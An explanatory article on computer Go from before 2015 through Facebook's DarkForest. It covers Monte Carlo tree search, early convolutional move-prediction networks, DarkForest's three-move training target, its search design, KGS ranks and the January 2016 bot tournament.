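# Facebook's DarkForest and DeepMind's AlphaGo, 2015 to 2016

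## Computer Go before 2015 and the first networks that predicted moves

Computer Go is the branch of artificial intelligence research that builds programs to play Go, an ancient Chinese board game for two players. Programs overtook the best human players at checkers and chess in the 1990s, but the strongest Go programs remained at amateur level for almost two more decades. In 2015, Facebook AI Research and Google DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought the year before, each built a Go program around a deep convolutional network. This is a neural network with many layers that applies the same small filters across a grid, such as a Go board. Both laboratories trained their networks to predict the moves of expert players. Facebook's DarkForest reached the level of a strong amateur. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, five games to none in October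 2015, and DeepMind announced the result in January 2016.

DarkForest and AlphaGo shared one central idea, which two research groups had published in December 2014, but they ended far apart in strength. This makes them useful for studying what an AI project's lead consists of and how long it lasts. Understanding the case requires a little knowledge of Go, one formula for comparing players, and an outline of the search method that every strong Go program used at the time.

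### The game and its ranks

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a 19 by 19 grid. Black moves first. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and all its stones are removed. The game ends when both players pass. Each side then counts its territory, the points it has surrounded or occupied, and White adds a bonus (commonly 7.5 points) for having moved second.

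Most of the skill in Go lies in judging which groups of stones will survive. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it and dead if its owner can no longer save it, although dead stones may stay on the board until the end of the game. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A single stone can decide whether a group of thirty lives or dies. The DarkForest paper, *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015), lists this sensitivity and the large number of legal moves as causes of the game's difficulty.

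Two tactical patterns also matter for programs. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a stone with one liberty, the defender extends to get two, and the attacker cuts it back to one. The chase zigzags across the board until the defender reaches the edge and loses all the chased stones. If one of the defender's own stones stands in the path, the defender escapes, so a stone in one corner can decide a fight in the opposite one. In a ko, the players could recapture a single stone from each other forever, repeating the same position, so the rules forbid immediate recapture. A player who wants the stone back first makes a threat elsewhere, then retakes the stone after the opponent answers the threat.

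Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan or higher for strong amateurs. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Amateur 5 kyu, amateur 5 dan and professional 5 dan are written 5k, 5d and 5p. When players of different rank meet, the weaker one may put handicap stones on the board before the game starts. The online server KGS, where both people and programs played, counts each handicap stone as one rank. KGS's *Rating System Math* warns that the relationship is probably not linear beyond a few stones.

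Researchers usually compare programs on the Elo scale, which turns a difference between two ratings into an expected winning rate:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A's rating is 230 points above B's, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−230/400)), or 79%, of the games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, equates this gap with roughly one amateur dan on the KGS server. KGS's formula has the same form, but uses ranks instead of ratings and a constant *k* in the exponent. A 79% winning rate for a difference of one rank corresponds to a *k* of about 1.3. The conversion is only approximate because KGS varies *k* with the strength of the players.

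A gap of two such steps gives the stronger player a 93% chance of winning, and a gap of four gives 99.5%. Winning every game against an opponent therefore shows only that a program is several ranks stronger. To learn how many, testers have to add handicap stones or find a stronger opponent.

### Searching with simulated games

Chess programs typically look ahead through sequences of moves and use an evaluation function to score the position at the end of each one. Looking ahead is harder in Go because there are far more sequences to search. Silver and colleagues estimated that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and lasts about 80 moves, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves. That gives roughly 10¹²⁴ possible sequences for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go.

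The second part, evaluating positions, was the worse obstacle, according to *Go-bot, go*, a magazine article by Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), three researchers with long experience of game programs. A chess program can add up the value of the pieces, adjust for where they stand, and get a decent estimate of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and counting them gives little indication of who is winning. The result depends on which groups will live and which empty areas will become territory, and those questions depend on fights that may not finish for another hundred moves. An evaluation function for Go would have to determine, without looking ahead, much of what the search was meant to find out.

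Around 2006 several groups avoided the problem of scoring unfinished positions by having their programs play each position out to the end many times, with random or nearly random moves, and count the wins. Each simulated game is called a rollout. A finished game is easy to score, and the share of rollouts that Black wins estimates Black's chances. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of moves and spends most of the rollouts on the moves that have done well so far.

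One pass of the search has four steps, and a small example shows them. Black is to move and has three candidates, A, B and C. The program has run ten passes already. To pick a branch it needs a rule that favours moves with good results and also gives little-tried moves a chance. A standard rule adds a bonus to the winning rate:

$$\text{score} = \frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here *w* is the number of wins for the move, *n* the number of passes through it, *N* the total number of passes, and *c* a constant, set to 1 in this example.

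| Move | Wins / passes | Winning rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 / 5 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.48 |
| B | 2 / 3 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 1.54 |
| C | 0 / 2 | 0.00 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

In the selection step, the program follows the move with the highest score, which is B, although A has the better record. It is then White's turn, and the program applies the same rule from White's side until it reaches a reply it has not yet tried. In the expansion step, it adds that reply to the tree as a new node. In the rollout step, it plays quick moves for both sides from the new position until the game ends. If Black wins, the program adds the result to each node on the path back to the root in the backup step. The new node then stands at 1/1, move B at 3/4, and the root at 7/11 instead of 6/10. The program discards the rollout moves and keeps only the counts.

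On the next pass B scores 1.52 and A scores 1.49, so the search goes down B again. If Black had lost the rollout, B would be at 2/4 with a score of 1.27, and the search would have gone down A instead. After many thousands of passes, the tree is deep along the promising lines and shallow elsewhere. The program can stop at any time and play the move with the most wins. It does not play the move with the highest win rate because, as Schaeffer and colleagues explain, 7 wins in 10 trials is a higher rate than 65,000 in 100,000 but much less certain.

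Programs that used purely random rollouts already played respectably, and a little knowledge of the game improved them. Programmers biased the rollouts towards natural replies, such as saving a stone from immediate capture, or gave the program a library of 3×3 patterns. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the commercial program Crazy Stone, took common patterns from expert games and fitted a model that predicted which move an expert would choose. Crazy Stone used these predictions to guide its tree search, years before anyone did so with a deep network, and used a faster version of the model to pick moves in the rollouts. The probability that such a model gives a move before the search has examined it is called the move's prior.

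In a rollout, both sides play poorly, and more speed only partly made up for this. If a group lives only through one exact sequence of replies, random play will usually miss the sequence, and the group will look dead in the counts. Silver and colleagues describe evaluation by rollouts as frequently inaccurate, and they set out to solve this problem.

### How strong the programs were by 2014

The two strongest programs of the period, Zen and Crazy Stone, were commercial. Zen reached 5 dan on KGS in 2011, running on a cluster of 26 processor cores. In 2012 it beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional of the top rank, 9 dan, first with a handicap of five stones and then with four. Crazy Stone beat another 9-dan professional, Yoshio Ishida, with four stones in 2013. Schaeffer and colleagues took this win to mean that Crazy Stone played like a very strong amateur. In its best-known match on even terms,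 a best-of-five in 2014, Crazy Stone won the first game by a point and a half but lost the match to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, which is consistent with their assessment. Open-source programs were weaker. The strongest, Pachi, held 2 dan on KGS with 100,000 simulations per move.

That left programs several ranks below the professionals. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in July 2014 that programs had improved dramatically after researchers first applied Monte Carlo methods to Go around 2005, but that progress had slowed in the last few years. They expected programs to match the best humans "eventually" but gave no date. They proposed getting there by "enhancing the power of randomness with a dash of knowledge", which meant better rollouts with a few more patterns. They also noted that no machine learning approach had yet truly succeeded at teaching a program to evaluate positions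 in an arbitrary game from its rules alone.

Later accounts repeat that a computer win over a professional had been expected to be at least a decade away. Silver and colleagues gave this figure, as did Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* (2016). Both wrote after the win, when a long forecast made the result more impressive, so the figure is better treated as a rough report of the mood than as a measured consensus. It does fit what was visible in mid-2014, when the recent trend in search programs gave no reason to expect professional strength soon. A forecast based on that trend would have missed the large improvement in move prediction that was about to come.

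### From small networks to deep ones

Predicting a move is a classification problem, like naming the object in a photograph. The input is a position from a recorded game, and the label is the point where the expert played, one of 361 possible labels. Training on labelled examples is called supervised learning. Models are usually judged by their accuracy, which is the share of positions from games not used in training where the model's first choice is the expert's move. A network of this type gives every point on the board a probability, and researchers later called it a policy network.

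A convolutional network suits the task because a Go shape means much the same wherever on the board it appears. The network receives the position as a stack of 19 by 19 grids, called planes. One plane marks the player's own stones with ones, another the opponent's, and others may mark facts such as how many liberties each group has. Each filter in the first layer slides over the whole board, responding to some local arrangement within a small square of points. The second layer does the same to the output of the first. Each layer can draw on a wider area than the last, so a deep network can connect a local shape with stones far away.

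In *Mimicking Go Experts with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sutskever and Nair (2008) trained networks on records of professional games to predict the next move from the current position and the previous moves. The networks had two layers, typically fifteen 7-by-7 filters followed by a single 5-by-5 filter. One network predicted 34.6% of expert moves, and an average over several reached 36.9%, which equalled the best pattern-based models of the time. Without the previous moves, the single network's accuracy dropped to 21.8%. Players often answer close to where the opponent has just played, and a model can exploit that habit without understanding the position. The network was too weak to be useful as a player.

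Over the next six years, better hand-made features slowly raised the record for move prediction. By 2013 the best such model correctly predicted about 41% of moves in games from KGS. These models also played poorly on their own, and some lost to the free program GNU Go, according to their makers. From 2012 onward, deep convolutional networks transformed image recognition. Graphics processors (GPUs) had made it practical to train networks with many layers on millions of examples, and Go game records were plentiful.

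Two papers that applied deep convolutional networks to Go appeared in December 2014. The earlier was *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* by Clark and Storkey (2014), a student and his supervisor at the University of Edinburgh. They used 81,000 professional games from GoGoD, a commercial archive, and 86,000 games by high-ranked players on KGS. Each collection yielded about 16.5 million pairs of a position and the move that followed. Their best network had eight layers, seven convolutional and one in which every unit connects to the whole board. Training took about four days on one consumer graphics card, an Nvidia GTX 780.

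They made two unusual choices. First, they deliberately left the previous moves out of the input. They said they wanted to learn whether a network could pick up knowledge of Go, and they suspected that a network that relied on the last move would play badly once its opponent, or the network itself, made moves that no expert would make. Second, they built the symmetry of the board into the weights. A mirrored Go position is equivalent to the original, so they forced each filter to be symmetrical, which cut the number of free parameters to about an eighth. In tests on a smaller, five-layer network, removing the symmetry constraint lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 35.0%, and removing the planes that encode liberties lowered it by about one point.

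The full network predicted 41.1% of moves in the professional games and 44.4% in the KGS games. It played Go without search, choosing the legal point with the highest probability. Against GNU Go, a traditional program that did not use Monte Carlo search, it won 85% to 91% of its games, depending on the training data and the scoring rules. Against Fuego, an open-source MCTS program given ten seconds per move on two processor threads, it won 12% to 14%. Clark and Storkey estimated its rank at 4 to 5 kyu by guessing the ranks of GNU Go and Fuego under those settings and placing their network in between.

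The second paper, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), came from Google. It was written by Chris Maddison of the University of Toronto, Aja Huang and David Silver of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever of Google Brain, who had published the two-layer network in 2008. They took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games and held back 2 million for testing. Their largest network had twelve layers and 2.3 million parameters. They trained it with 50 copies running in parallel, each on its own GPU.

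Maddison and colleagues gave their network 36 input planes, against eight in the Edinburgh network. The planes included how recently each stone had been played, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a move would succeed as a ladder. Ordinary code computed the ladder plane with a small search before the network ran, but the plane helped only a little. Another nine of these planes gave the rank of the player whose move the network was to predict. KGS holds many more games by weaker dan players than by the strongest, so a network that learned from all of them equally would mostly imitate the weaker players. With the rank as an input, the researchers could train on all the games and then set the rank to 9 dan when the network played. Against a fixed opponent, the network won 49% of games when set to 1 dan and 68% when set to 9 dan.

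The twelve-layer network predicted 55.2% of the experts' moves, and its first ten choices contained the expert's move 94% of the time. The second figure matters more for search, because a program that looks at ten moves per position instead of 250 has 100 two-move sequences to examine instead of 62,500. Maddison and colleagues also compared the network with Huang, a 6 dan player and co-author of the paper, who guessed 52% of the moves correctly. That comparison is weak evidence of human-level prediction, because Huang was not an independent subject and the error margin of 5.8 points corresponds to a sample of only about 75 positions.

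### Accuracy and playing strength

Both groups tested their networks against GNU Go at its highest level, so their results can be compared to see how well prediction accuracy translated into playing strength.

| Network | Moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues, 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| Same group, 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
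| Same group, 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| Same group, 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| Same group, 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |
| Clark and Storkey, 5 layers, professional games | 36.8% | 71% |
| Same group, 8 layers, professional games | 41.1% | 87% |
| Same group, 8 layers, KGS games | 44.4% | 86% |

Within the DeepMind series, strength rises steeply with accuracy. Going from six layers to twelve added four points of accuracy and cut the losses from about 16% to 3%. Accuracy is a poor guide to strength, however, when comparing networks from different families. The five-layer Edinburgh network predicted slightly fewer moves than DeepMind's smallest network but won 71% of its games, compared with 3.4% for the DeepMind network. Part of this difference comes from the data, because professional games are harder to predict than KGS games, as the Edinburgh group's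 two figures for the same design suggest. The rest fits Clark and Storkey's suspicion that seeing the previous move lets a network predict some moves easily without making it a better player. Maddison and colleagues called this an interesting hypothesis but did not test it.

The larger DeepMind network was nevertheless the stronger player. Both networks played the same version of Fuego at ten seconds per move. The Edinburgh network won 12% of its games (14% after training on professional games), and the DeepMind network won 33%, although its opponent ran on faster processors. By the Elo formula, these win rates put the two networks about 200 points apart, close to one amateur rank.

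Against the better search programs, the results depended heavily on how long the opponent could search. Without any search of its own, the DeepMind network won 47% of its games against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts per move and 46% against MoGo, an early MCTS program, at 100,000. Maddison and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the network matched a state-of-the-art search that simulates two million positions per move. That is a fair description of the result against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts, but this is a reduced setting. At 100,000 rollouts, the level at which Pachi held 2 dan on KGS, the network won 11% of its games, and it won 12.5% against Fuego at 100,000. An 11% winning rate corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points, or a rank and a half, which would put the network at around 1 kyu or 1 dan. This estimate is based on a single opponent, and the group did not report any games against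 people.

The network played remarkably well for a program that looked no moves ahead. It handled openings, corner sequences, good shape and ko fights, but it sometimes misjudged whether a large group was alive and played on as if the fight had gone the other way. Search programs are good at judging such fights across the whole board, because a rollout plays every fight to its end. Maddison and colleagues concluded that neural networks and search might largely complement each other.

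They immediately tried combining the network with search. The network took 0.15 seconds to evaluate a batch of 128 positions, or about 850 positions a second, while the search on the same machine ran about 47,000 rollouts a second. Waiting for the network at every new node would have greatly slowed the search, so they ran the two in parallel. The search kept growing its tree while new positions queued for the GPU in batches of 128. After the GPU evaluated a batch, the program added the network's probabilities to the tree as priors for the moves from those positions. The search therefore ran without the network's probabilities for a position for about 0.15 seconds after adding it to the tree.

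The combined program beat the bare network in 68% of games with 10,000 rollouts per move and in 87% with 100,000, the latter a gain of about 325 Elo points. Maddison and colleagues did not report games between the combined program and Pachi, Zen or Crazy Stone. Its gain over the bare network, together with that network's deficit against Pachi, would place it near Pachi's rank of 2 dan. However, ratings inferred through different opponents are unreliable, and gains against a related program tend to look larger than gains against unrelated ones. On this evidence, DeepMind had a promising component at the end of 2014, but its program was still some ranks below the commercial ones.

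### Two groups, one idea, and a published recipe

The Edinburgh and DeepMind groups almost certainly worked independently. Maddison and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they had learned of the Edinburgh work only after doing their own, and that Clark and Storkey had "independently adopted a similar approach". Clark and Storkey did not cite the DeepMind paper, even in the revision they posted in January 2015. Differences in design also suggest independence. One group excluded previous moves, while the other relied on them. Clark and Storkey made symmetrical filters central to their design. Maddison and colleagues also tried them, but found a gain of one point in a three-layer network and none in a six-layer one, and concluded that the effect vanishes with size. Both groups built on Sutskever and Nair's 2008 network, at a time when GPUs and deep networks for images had become widely available.

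Both papers, available in the winter of 2014 to 2015, also pointed to the same next step, which was to run a network on a GPU beside an MCTS program and use it to supply the priors. Clark and Storkey called this the most obvious next step and thought such a system had a strong chance of surpassing every existing Go program. Maddison and colleagues had already built a first version.

Before Facebook's project began in 2015, DeepMind had published its result on move prediction, including the layer sizes, the input planes, the learning rates and the first scheme for joining the network to a search. Facebook's researchers, Tian and Zhu, cited earlier papers on move prediction, including DeepMind's, in the first lines of their own. They described DarkForest as an extension of the idea and trained it on the public KGS records, which Maddison and colleagues had also used at DeepMind. The first version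 of DarkForest, which predicted a single move, appeared on KGS on 31 August 2015, about eight months after the DeepMind paper. Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and Silver, who wrote that paper, were by then part of the team of twenty whose AlphaGo played Fan Hui five weeks later. Tian and Zhu's main addition, training the network to predict the next three moves instead of one, reached KGS with a second version in November 2015.

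## How DarkForest was built, May 2015 to January 2016

Yuandong Tian, who started DarkForest, was a computer vision specialist and had hardly played Go when he joined Facebook AI Research in 2015. That May he asked his intern Yan Zhu, a doctoral student at Rutgers University, about building a Go program, and the two "hit it off immediately", as Zhu recalled in Synced's *Ready, Set, Go! Meet Yuandong Tian*. They disagreed about how much the program's makers needed to know about the game. Zhu, an amateur player, thought a beginner could not judge the problem as well as a professional. Tian thought a Go program should depend on data and not on its programmers' skill. Facebook expected that solving Go would help refine the AI behind its social network, according to American Go E-Journal's *Google and Facebook Race to Solve Go* (2015).

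Tian and Zhu had no record in computer Go, but within about three months their first network played at 1 to 2 kyu. Synced gives the same level for the best deep-learning programs of the time. Zhu's internship ended in August. Tian refined the network alone for two more weeks and put it on KGS at the end of the month under the name darkforest. By his account, it was the first deep move-prediction network that anyone could play against on the server.

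Outsiders did not know at first who had made DarkForest. Nick Wedd suggested on the Computer-go mailing list on 3 November that it might be Facebook's. Coulom (2015), in *Facebook Go AI*, confirmed this on 23 November, when he posted the abstract of Tian and Zhu's paper. The two bots then online began playing rated games the same day.

Tian (2016), in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo*, described DarkForest as an exploratory project that one researcher had started on his own initiative. It lasted eight or nine months, and he counted three or four of them as concentrated work. Others helped with the engineering, most importantly Tudor Bosman, who built the distributed system that let the search use many machines.

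### A network that predicts three moves

DarkForest's network has twelve layers, the same depth as DeepMind's network of 2014, but 384 filters in nearly every layer instead of 128. Each filter combines the outputs of all the filters in the previous layer, so tripling the number of filters requires about nine times as much computation per position. Tian and Zhu trained the network in about two weeks on four Nvidia K40m GPUs. That was modest hardware even then, since DeepMind had used 50 GPUs at once for its much smaller network.

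Tian and Zhu used a simpler input than DeepMind's, leaving out the planes that ordinary code had computed for DeepMind's network, such as whether a ladder would work. Their standard set has 21 planes. Six encode the liberties of each side's groups, three mark the two colours and the empty points, two record how recently each stone was played, one marks a point forbidden by the ko rule, and nine encode a player's rank. An extended set of 25 adds the edge of the board, the distance from the centre, and a rough estimate of each side's territory.

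Their main new idea concerned the training target. Earlier networks had learned only the expert's next move. Tian and Zhu gave theirs three outputs and trained them on the expert's move, the opponent's reply, and the expert's move after that. If the moves in the game record are *m₁*, *m₂* and *m₃*, and *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃* are the probabilities from the three outputs, training tries to reduce the sum

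$$\text{error} = -\ln p_1(m_1) - \ln p_2(m_2) - \ln p_3(m_3)$$

If the network gives the expert's move a probability of 0.5, the reply 0.3, and the move after that 0.1, the three terms are 0.69, 1.20 and 2.30, and the error is their sum, 4.20. A one-move network has only the first term. The terms usually grow with distance because later moves are harder to foresee. When the program plays a game, it uses the first output and ignores the other two, so the extra targets are used only during training.

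The training algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the network's error. Together, these values are called the gradient, and each training step shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. With a single target, everything the network learns from a position comes from one move. Tian said he chose three targets because they make the gradient richer and the training easier. He and Zhu also hoped that a network forced to predict its own move after next would pick up plans that run over several moves.

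In a direct comparison, the three-move network's win rate against Pachi was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than a one-move network's, but the two versions predicted expert moves with nearly the same accuracy. The best DarkForest networks predicted about 57% of expert moves, compared with 55.2% for DeepMind's. Accuracy counts a reasonable alternative and a blunder equally as misses, and one blunder can lose a 250-move game. Three-move training may have made the misses less serious without making them rarer, although Tian and Zhu did not test this explanation.

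### Four versions and their strength

Tian and Zhu gave their successive programs similar names, and the results are hard to follow without keeping them apart.

| Version | Design | Games won against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| darkforest | One-move target, 21 planes, KGS games | 71.5% |
| darkfores1 | Three-move target, 25 planes, professional games | 88.7% |
| darkfores2 | As darkfores1, with a retuned learning rate | 94.3% |
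| darkfmcts3 | darkfores2 with tree search, here 5,000 passes per move | 100% |

The first three play without any search. DeepMind's network had won 47% of its games against Pachi at the same setting. If Pachi played equally well in both laboratories, darkforest was about 180 Elo points stronger than DeepMind's network, darkfores1 gained another 200 and darkfores2 another 130. The three-move target accounts for only part of this improvement. Darkforest gained its 180 points without it, apparently because it was wider, and darkfores1 also changed the input and the training games. Surprisingly, the last 130 points, more than half an amateur rank, came only from a better learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

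Darkfores2's lead over earlier networks was even wider against stronger settings of Pachi and Fuego. With both programs at 100,000 rollouts, it won about 73% of its games against Pachi and about 90% against Fuego, while DeepMind's network had won 11% and 12.5%. Pachi was ranked 2 dan on KGS at that setting, so a 73% score puts darkfores2 a little below 3 dan. This agrees well with the stable 3 dan rank it earned in rated games on KGS.

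In their abstract, Tian and Zhu compared this 3 dan with the 4 to 5 kyu that Clark and Storkey had estimated for the Edinburgh network, a difference of about seven ranks. This comparison overstates DarkForest's improvement, because DeepMind's network, from the same month as Edinburgh's, was already close to 1 dan. A fairer estimate is an improvement of two or three ranks over the best earlier network.

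The games against people also show how hard it is to measure a program's strength on a public server. Tian and Zhu first estimated 1 to 2 dan from unrated games. They reported that darkfores1 won 82.5% of its games against 1-dan players, 69% against 2-dan players and 62% against 3-dan players. By the Elo formula, these figures imply ranks of about 2.2, 2.6 and 3.4 dan, but a program's implied rank should not rise with the rank of its opponents. The discrepancy is partly due to small samples. Darkfores1 played only 29 games against 3-dan players and won 18, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 45% to 80%. Strong players may also have taken unrated games against a bot less seriously, so the rated results deserve more trust.

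On the first day of rated games, David (2015), a contributor to the Computer-go list, called 1 kyu without any search "pretty impressive". Two days later, as the rating settled, Anders Kierulf, who develops the Go software SmartGo, gave the rank as 1 dan in *Go at Facebook* (Kierulf, 2015). He thought this beat every earlier program that relied on patterns alone.

DarkForest's network, like DeepMind's, judged the whole board well and local fights badly. It chose good shapes, but it sometimes failed to make two eyes for a large group or miscounted a race between two groups to capture each other. It also lost some games because of ladders, which it had rarely seen in expert games because experts foresee the outcome and do not play them out. Tian and Zhu added a small separate search to read ladders. It was harder to stop the network from ranking almost any available ko capture first, however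 little was at stake. Tian noted that opponents could exploit this habit by using a worthless ko to rescue a large group. He compared the network to a strong player moving without thinking. It could not judge who was ahead, and he hoped search would make up for this.

### Adding the search

DarkForest's search follows the four steps of MCTS but uses the network differently from DeepMind's 2014 program. Tian and Zhu call one complete pass through the four steps a rollout, so their 1,000 rollouts are 1,000 passes, each ending in one simulated game.

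In the selection step, the program ranks the network's moves for a position by probability. It keeps moves from the top of the list until their probabilities add up to more than 0.8 or it reaches a fixed limit, usually three or five moves. If the network gives five moves probabilities of 0.45, 0.20, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05, the first four add up to 0.83, so a limit of five keeps four moves and a limit of three keeps three. If the top move has a probability of 0.85, the search considers only that move. The program then chooses among the kept moves by winning rate plus the usual bonus for little-tried moves.

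Once the candidate moves are chosen, the search makes no further use of the network's probabilities, so candidates with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.10 start on equal terms. A move that misses the cut is never explored, however long the search runs. A search that uses the probabilities as priors tries the likely moves first but can still reach an unlikely one given enough time.

DarkForest's expansion step is synchronized. Unlike DeepMind's 2014 program, it waits for the network's output before adding replies to a new position. This slows the search, but every branch in the tree starts from moves that the network recommended.

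The KGS version ran 2,048 search threads at once, and threads using the same numbers choose the same path and wait for the same evaluation. Tian and Zhu solved this by adding a random amount between 0 and 0.05 to each winning rate. A thread may then rank a move with 50 wins in 100 above one with 52, so the threads spread out over the tree. They reported that this sped up the search tremendously.

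In the rollout step, fast hand-written rules choose the moves. Tian added these rules from Pachi in December 2015. They match 3×3 patterns, attack groups that have one liberty, and look for the key point inside an enemy group where a move would stop it from making two eyes. They also avoid moves that leave the program's own stones with one liberty. Tian and Zhu acknowledged that Pachi's full set of rules still worked slightly better than their version.

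DarkForest judged positions only by these rollouts. It had no value network, a network that estimates who will win from the position alone. Tian found value networks difficult to train because each position supplies just one number to learn from. They hardly learned at all unless their first layers started from the weights of a move-prediction network.

Tian and Zhu tested the search against the bare networks over 200 games and against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts over 250.

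| Opponent and search setting | darkforest | darkfores1 | darkfores2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare network: 1,000 passes, up to 20 moves | 84.8% | 74.0% | 62.8% |
| Bare network: 1,000 passes, up to 3 moves | 91.6% | 89.6% | 79.2% |
| Bare network: 5,000 passes, up to 5 moves | 96.8% | 94.3% | 82.3% |
| Pachi: no search | 71.5% | 88.7% | 94.3% |
| Pachi: 1,000 passes, up to 20 moves | 91.2% | 92.0% | 95.2% |
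| Pachi: 1,000 passes, up to 3 moves | 95.2% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Pachi: 5,000 passes, up to 5 moves | 98.4% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

A narrower search did better with the same number of passes because it could look further ahead. A search that spreads 75,000 positions evenly can look about ten moves ahead if it considers three choices per move, but fewer than four moves ahead if it considers twenty. Narrowing helps only if the good move is usually among the three, and the results indicate that it was. Forcing the program to consider at least two moves everywhere, even where the network was nearly certain, made it much weaker.

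Keeping only two moves gave even better results against the bare network, but it made the program worse on KGS. The bare network misses the same moves as the search built on it, so it never exploits those oversights, whereas human players do.

Better networks also gained less from search. At 5,000 passes, search added about 590 Elo points to darkforest, 490 to darkfores1 and 270 to darkfores2. Tian and Zhu took this to mean that search makes up for a network's weaknesses, and a stronger network has fewer. They therefore warned against comparing their 84.8% after 1,000 passes with the 87% that DeepMind's program reached with 100,000 rollouts. DeepMind used a different network, and nobody knew how many positions it had evaluated during those rollouts.

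When the first version of the paper came out in November, Petr Baudis, one of Pachi's two developers, called the search results unconvincing in the mailing-list thread where David had praised the network. He estimated that Pachi could have used the extra thinking time to raise its own rollouts from 10,000 to about 150,000 per move, which made gains of 27, 4.5 and 1.2 points with the three networks look small. Kierulf called the combination of network and search "a mixed bag" and noted that one network evaluation took as long as about 3,000 rollouts. Both criticisms were sound for the results Tian and Zhu had published by then, which used a few thousand search passes at most. The program then improved quickly. The best combination beat Pachi in 95.5% of games in the November paper and in every game after Tian and Zhu had fixed some bugs, and it had not yet run on more than a handful of GPUs.

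### Forty-four GPUs and the January tournament

The version that played on KGS from around the start of 2016, darkfmcts3, used 44 K40m GPUs. It made 75,000 passes per move and took 13 seconds for each move. It considered only the network's top three moves for the first 140 moves and the top five after that, when local fights matter more. It kept searching during the opponent's turn.

A smaller version ran on one machine with four GPUs and made 5,000 passes in 8.8 seconds. This was about 142 passes per GPU per second, against about 131 for the large system, so Bosman's distributed system lost less than a tenth of its speed per GPU when it went from 4 GPUs to 44. The 44 GPUs together still made only about 5,800 passes a second, about an eighth of the rate that DeepMind's 2014 program reached on one machine without waiting for its network. DarkForest relied on a small number of carefully chosen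 passes, and each pass took a lot of computation because the network was wide. The code that Facebook released in June 2016 supports one to four GPUs, and Facebook AI Research's *DarkForest*, the notes to that release, confirmed that the competition version had used more computing power.

Darkfmcts3 held a stable 5-dan rank on KGS, two ranks above its network alone. It beat Zen once and split two games with a Korean 6-dan professional who gave it four handicap stones. Zen had done about as well by 2012. In less than a year, Tian's project had matched, but not surpassed, what the commercial programs had achieved by conventional means over many years.

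The KGS bot tournament on 10 January 2016 was DarkForest's first test against all the leading programs entered. *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016), the organiser's account, records that Zen and the Korean program DolBaram each won six of their seven games, with Zen placed first on a tie-break. Darkfmcts3 won five and came third. It had by far the most computing power in the field, running on 64 GPUs and making 110,000 search passes per move. Zen ran on four ordinary computers with 64 processor cores in all, and DolBaram on a single rented machine with 18.

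darkfmcts3 lost two games, both on time. Each side had 29 minutes and then had to play every ten moves within 30 seconds (KGS, 2016). A program that spends 13 seconds a move uses up the 29 minutes after about 134 of its own moves, and then forfeits unless it speeds up to an average of three seconds a move. Tian and Zhu blamed a bug in the time management. They wrote in a footnote that darkfmcts3 would otherwise have won first place, because it had been winning against Zen when its time ran out.

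The organiser agreed that darkfmcts3 had a won position against Zen, but winning that game would not necessarily have given it first place. Reversing that result alone would leave darkfmcts3 and DolBaram with six wins each and Zen with five. The organiser's table lists two tie-breaks. The total number of wins by a program's opponents would have been 22 for both, and the total for only the opponents it beat would have been 17 for DolBaram and 16 for darkfmcts3. DolBaram had also won their direct game in round 4, when darkfmcts3 ran out of time in a position the organiser thought was lost. The reversed result would have changed the pairings of the last two rounds, so we can't be certain how the tournament would have ended. It seems fair to say that without the bug, DarkForest would have shared the lead.

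### Known weaknesses and plans

Tian and Zhu listed three weaknesses that search had not fixed, the first of which came from the narrow tree. The search considered only the network's top three or five moves, so it could miss the one unusual move that a group's life depended on. The program also sometimes played elsewhere for no reason in the middle of a tight fight.

Because the network gave ko moves high probabilities, the program could fight a single ko decently by following the usual sequence of capture, threat and recapture, but it played badly with two kos on the board at once. It also played badly when it was behind, as MCTS programs commonly do. If nearly every rollout ends in a loss, all moves look equally bad, and the search drifts towards moves that work only if the opponent makes a gross mistake.

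Tian and Zhu wanted to develop a single system in which the network and the search would improve each other. DarkForest's network stopped learning when training ended, so it did not learn from the better moves that the search often found. They suggested updating the network whenever the search found a better move than the network had proposed, so that the network would be more likely to propose that move in similar positions. To get more training signal from each search, they considered also learning from every position along the best line it had found, or updating the network while the search was still running.

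Tian and Zhu also proposed training two networks together as an actor-critic pair, a standard arrangement in reinforcement learning. The actor would predict the next move, and the critic would evaluate the current position. DarkForest used hand-written rollouts for that evaluation. They suggested training the network on life-and-death problems too, as human students do, because these isolate local fights with few variations.

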